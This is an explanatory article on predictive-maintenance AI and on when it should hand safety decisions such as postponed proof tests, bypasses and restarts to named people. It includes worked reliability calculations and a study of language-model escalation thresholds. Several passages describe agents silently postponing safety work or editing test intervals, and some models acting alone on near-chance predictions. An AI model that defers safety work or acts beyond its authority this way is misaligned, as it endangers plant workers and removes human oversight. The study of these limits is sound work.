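# When predictive-maintenance AI should hand safety decisions to technicians

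## What does predictive-maintenance AI do, and where does a technician come in?

Predictive maintenance means scheduling repairs according to a machine's measured condition and predicted failure rather than a fixed calendar. Sensors on a pump, compressor or turbine record vibration, temperature, pressure and electrical current. Software compares the readings with the machine's normal behaviour, detects developing faults and estimates how long the affected part will last. Traditionally, an engineer received this estimate and decided what to do. Newer systems also draft the work order, the document that specifies a crew's job, the machine and the deadline. Letting these systems issue the order as well may take little more than a change of software permissions.

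Most maintenance decisions are about money. Some concern safety-critical faults, which could injure people or release a hazard, and there the plant has to settle whether the software sets the schedule or passes the case, with its evidence, to a named person who has the authority to decide. The word for passing it on is escalation, or handing over. (Writers on AI often say "deferring", but to a maintenance planner that means postponing the job.)

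### Three ways to time a repair

The simplest policy is run-to-failure, in which nobody services the machine until it breaks. This is reasonable for a cheap fan with a spare on the shelf. Under calendar-based maintenance, a crew services the machine at fixed intervals, usually the manufacturer's. This prevents some breakdowns, but the crew also opens up healthy machines and misses those that wear faster than expected. Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, in *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management*, show the mismatch between scheduled servicing and the need for repairs in the 2017 records of one chiller, a machine that cools water, at an IBM data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York. Preventive jobs were spread evenly across the year, while corrective jobs clustered in the summer, when the cooling load peaks.

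Predictive maintenance schedules work according to measurements of a machine's condition. It works only for faults that develop gradually and leave a trace. According to *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on failure prediction, the value of any prediction depends on how well engineers understand the way the fault progresses. The software cannot predict the failure of a part that snaps without warning, so most plants use a mixture of all three policies.

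### One signal, from sensor to repair

In this invented example, vibration at a compressor bearing in an ammonia refrigeration plant has been rising for weeks. The monitoring software estimates the bearing's remaining life at a mean of 60 days, with a standard deviation of 20 days. A crew could change the bearing at little extra cost during a planned shutdown in 45 days. If the worn bearing lets the shaft move too far, the shaft seal could fail and release ammonia, which is toxic, into a room where people work.

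Several programs, often from different vendors, have usually processed the signal before anyone sees a figure like "60 days". ISO's *Assessing the health of industrial machinery* (2003) attributes the need for a common standard, ISO 13374, to the difficulty of exchanging data between such programs. The standard's second part, ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), divides the processing into six blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advisory generation.

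On the compressor, data acquisition means an accelerometer on the bearing housing, which turns the shaking of the metal into a stream of numbers. Data manipulation turns that stream into a spectrum, a chart of how strong the vibration is at each frequency. The spectrum is useful because bearing damage has its own frequencies. In a simple ball bearing with a fixed outer ring, *n* balls of diameter *d* run on a circle of diameter *D* while the shaft turns *f* times a second, and the balls strike a pit in the outer ring

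(*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − *d*/*D*)

times a second. With nine balls, a diameter ratio of 0.2 and 50 turns a second, that comes to 180 strikes a second. A growing peak at 180 hertz therefore suggests a pitted outer ring, while a peak at 50 hertz, the shaft's own speed, more often suggests an unbalanced rotor.

State detection raises an alarm when the peak rises above its usual level. Health assessment diagnoses the fault and its severity, and prognostic assessment estimates remaining life. Machine learning has made most of its progress in these three blocks. In a review of the field, *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance*, Di Maggio (2025) describes convolutional neural networks as the benchmark method for diagnosing rotating machines from vibration, and recurrent networks, which process sequences, as well suited to estimating remaining life. The review also reports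 that training data remain scarce and unbalanced because real failures are rare, and that performance drops on machines or operating conditions unlike those in the data. An ammonia compressor that has never had a seal failure, for example, has no record of one for a model to train on.

Advisory generation, the last block in the standard's processing chain, produces a recommendation such as "replace the bearing at the planned shutdown". A planner turns the recommendation into a work order with a priority, a date, spare parts and permits, and a supervisor approves it. A technician then isolates the machine, opens it and changes the bearing. The technician is also the first person to see the part. In ISO's 2025 standard, the post-mortem is a full phase of condition monitoring, after detection, diagnosis, prognosis and recommendation. Without the technician's findings, nobody learns whether the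 prediction was accurate.

Instruments have long taken the measurements and raised the alarms, and people traditionally took over at the diagnosis. A vibration analyst read the spectrum, a reliability engineer judged how long the part would last, and the planner and supervisor set the date for the work. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2003), the first part of ISO 13374, lists operators, an operations engineer, a reliability analyst and management as the responsible personnel. Each of them could add information that the sensors don't capture, so automating a step removes a chance for someone to mention it. For example, the standby compressor may be in pieces, or an operator may have smelled ammonia near the seal that morning.

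### How much time is left

ISO defines remaining useful life (RUL) as the time left before a system's health falls below a defined failure threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice changes the RUL a good deal. Plants commonly define failure as the vibration level at which they would stop the machine, which ISO notes is normally lower than the level at which the part fails. If a screen shows only "RUL: 60 days", a technician can't tell whether the machine is 60 days from the stopping level or from a seized bearing.

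The estimate is also inherently uncertain. In its 2025 standard, ISO acknowledges that there can be "no exactitude" in predicting a machine's deterioration and asks for a stated level of confidence. An RUL should be expressed as a distribution, which a single number can only summarize. In the illustration, the average RUL is 60 days, so the shutdown on day 45 leaves a margin of 15 days, only three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bearing has about a 23% chance of reaching its failure threshold before the shutdown.

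The 23% refers to the bearing, but the danger to people comes from the seal. In ISO's example of an oil pump, vibration from a faulty bearing starts a seal failure, the seal deteriorates faster than the bearing did, and the loss of oil pressure then begins to damage the impeller. The standard requires a prognosis to account for existing faults that cause new ones. If the ammonia compressor behaves like that pump, gas could escape while the bearing still has weeks of life left, and even an accurate RUL for the bearing would be the wrong basis for scheduling maintenance.

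A related quantity, the P-F interval, is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault (P, for potential failure) and the failure itself (F). It limits what any programme of inspections can catch. Suppose a bearing fault takes eight weeks to go from first sign to failure, and a technician checks the bearing with a handheld vibration meter every twelve weeks. A fault that becomes detectable in the first four weeks after a visit will destroy the bearing before the next one. If faults begin at random times, the technician will miss one in three, however good the meter is. With a visit every four weeks, the technician can find every such fault at least four weeks before failure.

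Permanent sensors shrink the gap between inspections to almost nothing, which is much of their appeal, but they do not lengthen the P-F interval. Ordering a bearing, finding a crew and getting a permit all use up time in that interval, and so does leaving a warning unread in a queue. ISO therefore says that alert limits typically depend on the lead time maintenance needs. An escalation with a correct diagnosis can still fail by coming too late.

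### Monitoring gives advice, protection stops the machine

Condition monitoring works over days to months and produces advice. Many large machines also have a machinery protection system, which automatically shuts the machine down, or "trips" it. *Bridging the gap between machinery protection and condition monitoring*, an article by Meggitt, which makes such equipment, takes the distinction from American Petroleum Institute Standard 670. Protection is meant to prevent injury, damage to the machine and harm to the environment, while monitoring is meant to keep the machine available as much of the time as possible.

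A protection system compares a few simple measurements, such as the overall vibration level, with fixed limits. The engineering blog Vibrationdata describes the usual two limits, a lower one that raises an alert so that staff can plan maintenance and an upper one that trips the machine. Vibsens' *Machinery Protection / Diagnosis System*, a vendor document, reproduces API 670 clauses that give the system 100 milliseconds to detect the condition and initiate the alarm or shutdown. The relay delay is set separately. Meggitt's *General API 670 requirements for machinery protection systems* explains that the relay commonly signals a control system, which then stops the machine safely. The whole sequence normally takes seconds. These clauses date from the fifth edition of 2014; the American Petroleum Institute published a newer edition, *Machinery Protection Systems*, in July 2025.

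Escalation cannot replace a trip, because nobody can read a message, think about it and press a button in 100 milliseconds. Emerson's *Rotating Machinery Protection and API Standard 670*, another vendor's article, offers a workable rule. A machine needs protection if the failure is violent and takes milliseconds, while predictive monitoring may be the right approach if it takes hours, days or months. The 2014 edition of API 670 allows the two systems to share hardware only if monitoring cannot impede protection. Meggitt adds that in a combined unit only the protection side may change the protection settings, though the monitoring side may read them. A predictive model may therefore report that a vibration is harmless, but it should not be able to raise the limit at which the compressor stops.

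A trip does not make escalation unnecessary either. It acts late, once the vibration is severe, and stopping the shaft does not empty the casing. In the illustration, a tripped compressor would still hold ammonia under pressure behind a damaged seal. Many vibration trips were never meant to protect people. A trade article in Digital Refining estimates that perhaps 10% of Standard 670 vibration, position and temperature systems belong to a safety instrumented function, an automatic safety action built to a specified reliability. It names bearing failure as the most common case with safety implications. This is only one article's estimate, but it is reason enough to check what a given trip is for before relying on it.

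### What language-model agents add

Conventional predictive software produces a score, a chart or an alert, and someone has to connect it with the machine's history and write the work order. An agent, a language model that works in steps and calls software tools, can do much of that connecting. IBM's CodeReAct, for example, runs at the Poughkeepsie data centre, and IBM has built it into Maximo, its maintenance-management software.

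*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes a system that answers engineers' maintenance requests by writing and running code. An engineer types a request that names a machine, a task and a period, for example to recommend work orders for a cooling-load anomaly on one chiller. The model writes out its reasoning, generates Python code, runs it on the maintenance data and examines the output, repeating these steps until it has an answer or reaches its step limit. The case study used data from 11 chillers, including 4,392 work orders, 1,995 sensor alerts and 542 anomalies. The old work orders contained only free text, often full of jargon, so the researchers first used software to label them with 137 standard failure and maintenance codes. Every later count or forecast depends on those labels.

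A version of the agent that runs without being asked collects new alerts and unresolved work orders, ranks them, sends recommended work orders to the maintenance system for "review and approval", and notifies staff. The agent now does the analyst's searching and part of the planner's drafting, but a person still releases the job. Zhou and colleagues report that automation sped up triage in the deployment, but critical work orders still needed human oversight.

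On 36 test requests, CodeReAct completed 72% with Granite, a small IBM language model, and 56% with Mistral-Large. Most failures were syntax errors, endless loops and missing variables, which are fairly easy to notice and probably less common with newer models. Extra rounds in which the model reviewed its failed attempt raised completion by up to 20%. The score measures whether the agent finished the task by calling the right functions, not whether an experienced technician would have agreed with its advice.

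Its forecasts of the next job look weaker. They come from a Markov model, which takes the type of the latest work order and picks the type that most often followed it in the previous two years. Zhou and Patel found that the model's first guess was right 29.4% of the time for one chiller and 65.4% for another. In the same case study, the most common job type made up 30.4% of the first chiller's orders and 68.3% of the second's. If those shares cover the same orders, always guessing the most common type would have done about as well. A stronger language model would not improve these forecasts, because the agent gets them from the Markov model.

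Site engineers reported diagnoses 25–40% faster and fewer unplanned outages, but this was an early deployment without a control group. Zhou and colleagues say that the people involved wanted longer validation and a comparison with simpler tools. Di Maggio's October 2025 review of the field reached a similar conclusion, that agents that inform and support decisions have near-term value, while more autonomy needs better benchmarks, governance and evidence of safety. The losses Zhou and colleagues quantify are from downtime, at $100,000 to over $1 million an hour by industry estimates. Downtime is the smaller worry for the ammonia compressor, and faster diagnoses on data-centre chillers are little guide to whether an agent should be free to leave that bearing until day 45.

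## Which maintenance decisions should stay with people?

Maintenance engineers had an answer to the problem of the ammonia-compressor bearing, at least in theory, long before software could schedule a repair. It comes from reliability-centred maintenance (RCM), which plans the upkeep of each part according to what happens if the part fails. Nowlan and Heap (1978) drew on their work at United Airlines to set out the method for the US Department of Defense in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*.

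### Cost settles some repairs, risk settles others

Nowlan and Heap sort failures into four classes by consequence. A failure with safety consequences could destroy the equipment and kill the people aboard an aircraft, which was their subject, or the people near the equipment in a plant. The cost of a failure with operational consequences includes lost output as well as the repair, while a failure with nonoperational consequences costs only the repair. The fourth class is the hidden failure, which operators don't notice because they don't need the function during normal operation. For example, a dead ammonia detector looks like a working one until there is a leak. The harm occurs only after the second failure, the leak, but Nowlan and Heap consider that harm when they classify the detector's failure.

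Maintenance is compulsory for failures that affect safety and for hidden failures. If maintenance cannot reduce a safety risk "to an acceptable level, the item must be redesigned to alter its failure consequences". In all other cases the consequences are economic, and preventive tasks "must be justified on economic grounds".

Suppose first that the compressor in the illustration pumps a harmless gas. Changing the bearing today would cost $30,000 more than changing it at the planned shutdown on day 45, and a forced stop before then would cost $100,000. With a 23% chance of a forced stop, waiting has an expected cost of $23,000, so the plant should wait. If a forced stop cost $200,000, the expected cost would be $46,000 and the plant should change the bearing now. Software can do this calculation as well as a planner can, and if it gets an input wrong, the plant loses money.

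When the casing contains ammonia, the $7,000 saving is irrelevant until somebody has established that the risk of a release over the next 45 days is acceptable. Nowlan and Heap describe an efficient maintenance programme as "subject to the constraints of satisfying safety requirements", which means choosing the cheapest schedule among those that are safe enough. If a programmer instead dropped the constraint, priced an injury at $10 million and let the software minimize total cost, a large enough production loss would justify any risk. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury would count as $10,000, so a $15,000 penalty for late delivery would outweigh it.

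The method has since become an industry standard. SAE International's *Evaluation Criteria for Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Processes* (2024) is a recent edition of JA1011, which the engineering society first issued in 1999. JA1011 gives the minimum criteria for calling a process RCM. They start with seven questions about each item: what it should do, how it can fail to do it, what causes the failure, what happens then, why that matters, what task would prevent it, and what to do if no suitable task exists. JA1011 refers to tolerable risk where Nowlan and Heap wrote "acceptable". Some summaries are stricter. WBDG, an online guide to building design, says safety must be ensured "at any cost" before cost-effectiveness counts. Taken literally, that would rule out running an ammonia compressor. "Tolerable" is more accurate, but someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and vibration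 data can't settle that.

The class of a failure can also change from one day to the next. According to Nowlan and Heap, designers can nearly always turn a safety consequence into an economic one by adding redundancy, a second item that does the job when the first fails. While the second item is out for repair, a failure of the first is therefore a safety matter again. A scheduler that relies on an "economic" label entered in a database three years ago will misclassify the failure. When information needed for a decision is missing, RCM's sensible default is to choose the option that best protects the equipment until there is a basis for another. For a maintenance agent, that would mean treating a fault as safety-critical until someone has classified it.

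### What one skipped test changes

A cost-minimizing scheduler can do the most damage unnoticed when failures are hidden. Suppose a shut-off valve in the compressor room is meant to close automatically when gas detectors sense ammonia. If the valve has seized open, the fault won't show during normal operation. It is found through a proof test, a periodic test for hidden faults.

Engineers express the danger as the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function will not work when something calls on it, averaged over the time between tests. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), works through the simplest version of the calculation. The formula in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* is

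average PFD ≈ *λ* × *T* / 2

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous faults that stay undetected until a test and *T* is the interval between tests. The chance that a fault arises during the interval is roughly *λ* × *T*. It may arise at any point, so on average it goes undiscovered for half the interval, hence the division by two. The approximation holds if the PFD is small, repairs are quick and demands are rare, at most one a year and at most twice as frequent as the tests.

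A shut-off function with two such faults per million hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours) has an average PFD of 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for such functions, each covering a tenfold range of PFD.

| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
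| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

With an average PFD of 0.0088, the function falls within SIL 2 and fails about once in 114 demands. A low enough PFD is necessary but not sufficient, because the level also depends on the hardware design and on how engineers developed the system. If a scheduler skips one test, the interval becomes two years and the average PFD rises to 0.0175, which is SIL 1. The function then fails about once in 57 demands, and on the day before the late test, the chance that the valve is already useless is about 3.5%.

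Even a two-month delay to fit a planned shutdown would take this function out of SIL 2, because it reaches the edge of that range at a test interval of 10,000 hours, about seven weeks after the test was due. One skipped test in ten years still leaves the average probability of failure on demand at 0.0105, just outside SIL 2, and the risk to someone in the compressor room in month 23 is higher than that average.

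Green (2016) concludes in *Proof Testing* that a plant that misses the prescribed test intervals does not achieve the risk reduction assigned to the safety function during design. A scheduler that skips one test has therefore changed the plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe enough to run, even though nobody has touched the hardware.

Operators have a strong commercial reason to change the proof test interval. Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden* describes them trying to shorten shutdowns and reduce maintenance, to which proof tests contribute a good deal. It names only three adjustable quantities in the calculation: the target PFD, the failure rates of the instruments and the test interval. Changing the target PFD means reopening the risk assessment, and changing the failure rates usually means buying better equipment. The test interval is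 a date in the maintenance software, which a scheduling agent can edit.

Continuous monitoring could make up for a postponed test only for the faults it can detect. In an HSE example, staff can test a valve fully only at a shutdown every four years. At an illustrative rate of 0.016 dangerous faults a year, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Staff can also move the valve part of the way every three months, which would reveal a stuck valve or a failed solenoid but not a valve that closes incompletely. That reduces the PFD to 0.015. Moving the valve every hour would barely reduce it further, because the faults that the partial test misses contribute 0.014. A model that watches the valve's signals all day has the same limitation, because the faults left untested come to account for most of the PFD, however reassuring the readings are.

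A plant can justify a longer interval, but it needs more data than one machine produces. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, calls such a change "a major decision" in its 2008 guideline for safety systems in the oil industry. Under its simpler method, the plant counts the dangerous undetected faults in a group of similar devices and divides by their total hours in service. The plant can consider doubling the interval only if this observed rate is less than half the rate assumed in design and its whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. In SINTEF's example, 800 smoke detectors were expected to have about 11 such faults in two years but had 2. The observed rate was 0.14 per million hours, with an upper confidence limit of 0.45, against 0.8 in design, so the detectors meet both conditions.

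The shut-off function in the illustration has no such population. Even if it never showed a fault, SINTEF's rule would require about 1.15 million hours of service, or 131 years for one device, before the confidence interval dropped below the design rate.

SINTEF also wants a review of matters that the statistics don't cover, including whether staff recorded every fault and classified it correctly, whether the tests could have found all the faults, whether the plant has since fitted a different make of detector, and why the vendor recommended the original interval. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), an update of the 2008 document, again includes methods for optimizing test intervals. An agent could run the statistics and assemble the records, but a person who knows the plant should answer the review questions, because most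 of them are about whether to believe those records.

### Five decisions to reserve

Nowlan and Heap's two compulsory classes suggest a criterion. A decision should go to a person if it would give people less protection than the plant has already approved, or expose them to a known danger for longer. In day-to-day maintenance this covers at least five decisions:

1. postponing work on a safety function, including its proof tests;
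2. extending a statutory inspection, meaning one that the law requires at set intervals, often of pressure vessels or lifting gear;
3. bypassing protection, for example by disabling a gas detector or a trip;
4. continuing to run a machine with a known dangerous fault;
5. returning equipment to service after work on it.

The proof-test calculation shows why the first decision should stay with people. A statutory inspection similarly checks for damage, such as corrosion under insulation, that the plant's sensors may not measure. Healthy readings are therefore weak evidence for postponing the inspection, and the plant may not have the legal power to postpone it on its own.

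An hour of bypass is worse than an hour's delay in testing, because the function's PFD is 1 while it is off. A week of bypass in a year adds 168/8,760, or 0.019, to the average PFD, more than twice what the shut-off function's hidden faults contribute over the whole year. About eleven hours of bypass a year would push that function out of SIL 2. Technicians need bypasses to test or repair a detector without shutting down the plant. A substitute, such as a person with a portable gas meter in the room, makes a bypass tolerable, but somebody has to confirm that the substitute is really there.

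The fourth decision is whether to run the bearing until day 45. The 23% estimate is useful evidence, but the decision also depends on things the sensors don't capture, on who has to enter the room and, above all, on how much risk the plant will accept.

Returning equipment to service restores its hazards. A compressor that technicians have isolated and emptied cannot release much ammonia until it is restarted. The restart is also the last chance to notice a closed isolation valve or a detector that someone forgot to switch back on, which are hidden failures that sensors may miss. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* describes a procedure that runs from obtaining permits to placing the system back in service and evaluating the results. The technician who did the work can report what they saw, but an agent can at most check that the report is complete.

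Each of these decisions should go to a specific post, because "a person" is too vague. SINTEF's guideline assigns tasks this way. Production staff run the plant when protection is degraded, log the overrides and arrange compensating measures. The person responsible for the safety system handles changes to test intervals, with help from the technical safety and automation departments. This division seems worth copying. A production manager who gains from a longer run shouldn't be the only one to approve a late test, and an agent that sends its request to whoever answers fastest would bypass the division.

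The list should also cover equipment without a SIL label. Wood points out in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that systems which reduce risk by less than a factor of ten, too little for SIL 1, can still contribute to safe operation, though there is very little guidance on handling them. An agent that looked only for SIL labels would probably miss most vibration trips.

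### Earlier alone, later with approval

The list suggests that a system should be allowed to move work to an earlier date without approval, but not to a later one. Bringing a job forward needlessly wastes a day of a crew's time and some of the part's remaining life, whereas somebody may be hurt if a job is wrongly postponed. RCM's conservative default is similar, as is SINTEF's wording, in which a test interval "can be considered doubled" after good experience but "must be halved" after bad.

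SINTEF's method requires the same statistical confidence to halve a test interval as to double it, and a more flexible version rounds every proposed change back towards the original interval. If several devices fail from one cause, such as a repeated calibration error, SINTEF recommends finding the cause instead of testing more often. It also warns that extra tests may introduce new failures through wear or human error. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* adds that staff cannot test some components without exposing themselves to pressure or toxic materials.

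Early maintenance may also achieve nothing. Airlines used to assume that more frequent overhauls made aircraft more reliable, until studies of failure data showed that many items were no more likely to fail as they aged. Nowlan and Heap report that an age limit has little or no effect on the overall failure rate of a complex item unless one kind of failure dominates. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 airliner scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10 scheduled them for seven. Nowlan and Heap say that savings on this scale did not reduce reliability. An agent free to bring overhauls forward could gradually recreate the old policy through work orders that each seem cautious.

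With the shut-off function, extra tests can even increase the risk. Suppose each test takes the function out of use for eight hours while the compressor keeps running with no substitute protection. The average PFD is then roughly

*λ* × *T* / 2 + 8 / *T*

with *T* in hours. The first term falls as tests become more frequent and the second rises. With yearly tests the total is 0.0097. It reaches its lowest value, 0.0057, with a test about every four months. With monthly tests it is 0.0117, so testing twelve times as often leaves the room less well protected than before. The figures are invented, but any test that disables protection has a point beyond which more testing does harm.

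Doing maintenance earlier can cause two other problems. A plant has a limited number of technicians, so bringing the bearing job forward may push a relief-valve test back, and a rule applied to one job at a time would allow it. Also, if a crew does a yearly proof test three months early and the next one stays on its old date, the tests are fifteen months apart. Although no one has postponed a test, the shut-off function then has an average PFD of 0.011, which is SIL 1 again.

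A narrower version of the rule seems defensible. The system may bring work forward without approval if the work neither opens hazardous equipment nor disables protection. Examples are an extra vibration reading, an oil sample or an inspection of the seal with a portable gas meter. It may also bring forward intrusive jobs where only money is at stake. For an intrusive job on hazardous equipment, it can order the parts and propose a date, but a person should approve the work. In every case, the system has to recalculate the next due date and check that the change delays no reserved job. It could therefore send someone to inspect the ammonia compressor's seal tonight, but a person would have to approve opening the casing tomorrow.

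### People postpone safety work too

The record of the North Sea oil industry gives reason to doubt the assumption that sending a decision to a person makes it safer. HSE's three-year inspection programme there, KP3, ended in 2007. According to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009), the physical state of the plant was "poor" at more than half of the sites inspected, and inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. Better information would not necessarily have helped. Powell, summarizing the programme's findings, wrote that many senior managers made inadequate use of the data they had on the condition of their installations.

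Overdue safety-critical maintenance remained a problem in 2014, when it averaged 8,900 man-hours per installation, according to industry figures in Offshore Engineer's *Tackling the backlog*. Companies had formally deferred nearly 4,000 of those hours, up from 700 in 2009. More recently, The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare ‘alarming’ safety failings in North Sea* described 28 inspection letters that raised serious issues at 15 installations, some with thousands of hours of safety-critical work outstanding. HSE (2025) found operators of floating production and storage vessels departing from their own integrity programmes. It also found inspection backlogs on these vessels that were not visible within the overall maintenance backlog.

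These figures don't show how many of the postponements were wrong, and they don't compare people with software. A deferred job may have a sound risk assessment and good temporary protection, and a backlog may reflect a shortage of technicians or offshore beds more than anyone's judgement. But the figures do show that a signature alone is not a safeguard. A system that refused to move a due date might well keep a plant safer than a manager who approves every request.

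That is a good reason to let software keep the date fixed, but a poor reason to let it choose a later one. An optimizer set to reduce downtime is biased toward delay, as the manager is, and it can postpone work at every installation at once. Software is well suited to making postponement hard to hide. It can count overdue safety work, require a reason before a late test is closed, and send the third postponement request for the same job to someone more senior. The person who approves a delay should then meet the standard an HSE official described to Energy Voice, by having "something equally effective in place" or getting on with the work. HSE's inspections already cover how operators assess the risk of deferring safety-critical maintenance, according to a British government answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

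The other objection is that a fixed list could slow urgent repairs. The list doesn't restrict emergency stops, and a technician can start an urgent repair without waiting for the software, but the repair may require a decision on the list. For example, replacing a faulty ammonia detector means bypassing the detector circuit. If this happens at night and the only person who can approve the bypass is asleep, the list would prolong the danger by leaving the room with a faulty detector until morning.

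Plants can prevent most such delays by giving someone on every shift the authority to decide, and by approving routine cases in advance with conditions. For example, they could allow a detector bypass of up to two hours if a technician and a gas meter are in the room. Process engineers should also decide beforehand what each machine will do by default if nobody answers. Stopping is probably right for the ammonia compressor, but it could be the more dangerous choice for a pump that cools a chemical reactor.

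## How sure must a system be before it acts alone, and do language models judge this well?

The reserved decisions go to a person however confident the software is. Far more decisions are ordinary ones, such as when to change the bearing on a cooling-water pump, where a mistake costs only money. An agent that asked a person about each one would save no work. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for when an agent should ask and tests whether language models follow it.

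### The threshold rule

Suppose a system has made a prediction that is right with probability *p*. If it asks a person, the plant pays for that person's time, *a*. If it acts alone and is right, the plant pays nothing extra, but if it is wrong, the plant pays for the error, *e*. Acting alone therefore costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average, and asking is cheaper whenever *a* is less than that. Rearranging gives the rule. The system should escalate when

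*p* < 1 − *a*/*e*

How sure the system must be before it acts alone depends only on how bad an error is relative to a check. It has to be at least 75% sure if an error is four times as bad as a check, and at least 99% sure if an error is a hundred times as bad.

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that the system is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for such a system any other threshold costs more on average. They also prove that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. For example, if the threshold is 99%, an agent that overstates its confidence by three percentage points would act when its true chance of being right is only 96%. If an error costs a hundred times as much as a check, acting on that case costs four times as much on average as asking. An underconfident agent asks for unnecessary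 checks, which wastes people's time.

The mathematics is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the reject option, under which a classifier answers only if its probability of being right exceeds a level set by how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 worked on learning to defer, in which the rejected case goes to an expert. As Shaikh (2026) describes it in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the predictor and the rule for handing over are trained together.

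Joint training lets the software account for the expert's strengths. If technicians often confuse bearing faults with gear faults but rarely miss a leak, the system can learn to keep the bearing and gear cases and pass on suspected leaks, even when it is equally sure of both. But joint training needs the expert's own answers to many past cases, which few maintenance departments are likely to have on file.

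### How long may the compressor wait?

If the compressor bearing's time to failure follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation of 20, the bearing has about a 23% chance of failing before the shutdown on day 45. Leaving aside the ammonia for now, if a check by a vibration analyst costs $400 and a failure before the shutdown costs $40,000, the system has to be 99% sure that the bearing will last before it waits without asking. It is only 77% sure, and waiting without asking would cost about $9,100 on average. The system would be justified in doing so only if a failure cost less than about $1,800.

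Asking does not commit the plant to an early repair. The analyst may look at the spectrum, take another reading and agree to wait.

An earlier shutdown could meet the requirement. On a bell curve with a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation of 20, 1% of cases fall below 13.4 days (60 − 2.33 × 20). The system may therefore decide on its own to wait only if the shutdown is within about 13 days.

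If the ammonia is put back and an error costs $4 million, the required confidence rises to 99.99%, which corresponds to 3.72 standard deviations. Since 60 − 3.72 × 20 is −14.4, no date qualifies, and the system always has to hand the decision to a technician.

The list of reserved decisions applies regardless of what a check costs. Under the cost rule, however, if the only useful check meant stopping the compressor and cost $40,000, an error would again cost a hundred times as much as asking, so the system could leave the bearing for 13 days without telling anyone.

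The calculation has to cover the whole wait until the next realistic opportunity for a repair, because a system that checks only one day at a time can let the risk build up. Suppose that each morning it calculates only the chance that the bearing will fail within the next 24 hours. If no new evidence arrives, that chance stays below 1% until day 35. The system would decide alone to wait for five weeks, within its limit every day, and by then the bearing would have had about an 11% chance of failing. At $40,000 a failure, putting off a $400 check would have exposed the plant to an expected loss of about $4,200.

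### Why the tail of the distribution is unreliable

The calculation oddly rules out waiting even until tomorrow because the bell curve it uses has no lower limit. The curve gives a 0.13% chance that the bearing failed before today, which is impossible because the compressor is still running. That chance alone is more than ten times the permitted risk of 0.01%.

Reliability engineers often model lifetimes with other curves, such as the Weibull and lognormal distributions, which start at zero. In the table below, all three curves have a mean of 60 days and a standard deviation of 20 days.

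| Distribution | Chance of failure before day 45 | Longest wait at 99% confidence | Longest wait at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23% | 13 days | none |
| Weibull | 24% | 17 days | 4 days |
| Lognormal | 23% | 27 days | 17 days |

The curves are nearly identical at day 45, but at 99% confidence the longest permitted wait varies by a factor of two. At 99.99%, it is zero under one curve and 17 days under another. The answer therefore depends on which curve a programmer chose, perhaps for convenience. The plant's records cannot show which curve is right, because checking a one-in-10,000 event takes far more bearings than any plant has replaced.

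The curve also leaves out ways the whole forecast can be wrong. The accelerometer may have come loose, the fault may be in a different part, or the plant may run the compressor harder during a heatwave than in the months the forecast is based on. Suppose one diagnosis in 500 is wrong and half of those machines fail before the shutdown. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, ten times the permitted 0.01%, whichever curve the programmer picked. If a decision requires 99.99% confidence, the software should therefore ask a technician, whatever confidence it calculates.

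### Eight language models, eight different thresholds

Conventional remaining useful life (RUL) software bases its estimate on a probability distribution, but an agent built on a language model often has no such distribution when it decides whether to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini and two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5.

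The four main tasks came from large sets of real records. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. Each model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate it to a human. Most prompts also included an accuracy signal, a sentence on how well a simple rule had predicted similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with higher and lower stated accuracy to find the level at which each model stopped escalating and began to act.

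Each model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalated half the cases, estimated by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it often acted alone on predictions little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano's was 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the threshold was above 100%, so the fitted line predicts mostly escalation even when predictions are always correct. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini had a lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Switching to another model from the same vendor could therefore change how often a plant calls its technicians, even if its settings stay the same.

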